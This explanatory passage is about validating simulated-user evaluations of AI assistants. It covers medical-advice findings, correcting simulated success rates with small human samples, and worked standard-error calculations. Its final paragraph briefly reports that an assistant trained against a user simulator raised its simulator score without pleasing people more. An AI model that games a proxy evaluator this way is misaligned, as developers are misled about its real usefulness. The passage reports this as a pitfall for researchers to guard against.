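This result supports the automatic score, but it supports replacing people with simulated users only if the score was calculated from their conversations. A score can be accurate for human conversations even if conversations with simulated users are quite different. In this study, simulated users spoke to the assistants far more often than people did. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity to people was 0.89 for the length of what they said but only 0.05 for how often they spoke. An assistant that handles frequent questions well could therefore have an advantage with simulated users that it wouldn't have with people.

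*Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeated ten published studies of AI assistants with simulated participants and reports that the simulations reproduced the core conclusions. Reproducing a conclusion such as "people prefer gentle interruptions" is a much weaker test than predicting how many people prefer them. The original papers may also have been in the language models' training data. Such simulations could still help researchers find faults in a study's design before they recruit anyone.

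A test without people can miss much of what goes wrong when people use a language model for medical advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked them what condition might be involved and what care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked. When the models worked on the scenarios alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

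Bean and colleagues also tested the models with simulated patients, but those tests didn't predict the failures they saw with people. The models evidently had the medical knowledge, so the problem lay in the exchange between person and model. A test would miss this problem if the simulated patient reported every relevant symptom and accepted the right suggestion. The three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but showing that would require another test with people.

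### Correcting a simulated result with a small human sample

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of assistants, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easier and harder ones from each domain. If this smaller set is a random sample of the tasks, the human results can also be used to correct the simulated success rate, a method called prediction-powered inference.

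Let S be 1 if the assistant succeeds with the simulated user on a task and 0 if it fails, and let H be the same for a person. The developer runs N tasks with the simulator alone and another n tasks with both. The corrected success rate is

(mean of S over the N tasks) + (mean of H − S over the n paired tasks).

The second term estimates the average difference between results with people and results with the simulator, and adding it removes the simulator's average error. Suppose the assistant succeeds in 75% of 1,000 simulated tasks. On 100 paired tasks, it succeeds 74 times with the simulator and 64 times with people. The mean difference is −10 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 75 − 10 = 65%.

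People alone would have given 64%, so the correction is worthwhile only if it makes the estimate more precise. That depends on whether the person and the simulator succeed on the same tasks. Here are two invented cases with identical totals:

| Success on the 100 paired tasks | Close agreement | Poor agreement |
|---|---|---|
| With both | 62 | 48 |
| With the simulator only | 12 | 26 |
| With the person only | 2 | 16 |
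| With neither | 24 | 10 |

The standard error of the corrected rate, which measures its uncertainty, is

√(Var(S)/N + Var(H − S)/n).

When simulated and human results agree closely, H − S differs from zero on only 14 tasks. The variance of this difference is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, and the standard error of the combined estimate is √(0.1875/1,000 + 0.13/100) = 3.9 percentage points. The 100 human results alone have a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36/100) = 4.8 points. To reach 3.9 points without the simulator, the developer would need about 155 human conversations, so the simulation saves about 55.

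If agreement is poor, the person and the simulator get different results on 42 tasks. The variance rises to 0.42 − 0.10² = 0.41 and the standard error to 6.5 points. This is worse than ignoring the simulator, because the 100 human conversations now give only as much precision as about 54 would give without it.

Whether the simulator saves effort depends on the correlation between H and S across tasks, not on the size of its average error. The simulator's average result was ten points too high in both cases, but the correlation is about 0.70 in the first and 0.03 in the second. If H and S vary about equally and N is very large, the correction helps only when this correlation is above 0.5.

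A weighted version avoids the loss in the second case. It starts from the human results and adds only part of the information from the simulator:

(mean of H over the n tasks) + w × (mean of S over the N tasks − mean of S over the n tasks).

With w = 1 this is the same as the first formula, and with w = 0 it does not use the simulator. The best weight is about 0.69 in the first case, which lowers the standard error to 3.6 points. In the second case it is about 0.03, and the standard error stays at 4.8. The developer can estimate the weight from the paired tasks, but the estimate will be unreliable if there are very few of them.

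Running the simulator several times on each task and averaging can also help, because it reduces the effect of chance on the simulator's results. But people's results vary too, so even a perfect simulator won't always match the one person who happened to do the task.

The correction works only for people like those in the human sample. On the 18 tasks chosen by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulated success rate was 50.0%. A correction based on speakers of Standard American English would add 0.6 percentage points, while one based on speakers of African American Vernacular English would subtract 10.6. Applying the Standard American English correction to speakers of African American Vernacular English would therefore overstate the assistant's success by 11.2 points. Similarly, if all the participants play customers by following a sheet, the corrected figure predicts success with people playing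 that role rather than with real customers.

Developers also need a separate correction for each assistant, because a simulator may favour one over another. To compare two assistants, they can have people test both on the same sample of tasks and apply the formula to the difference between them. Developers need new human results for each new version, especially one trained with the same simulator. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, such training greatly raised an assistant's score with the simulator but not its appeal to people, so a correction measured beforehand would have missed almost all of the error.
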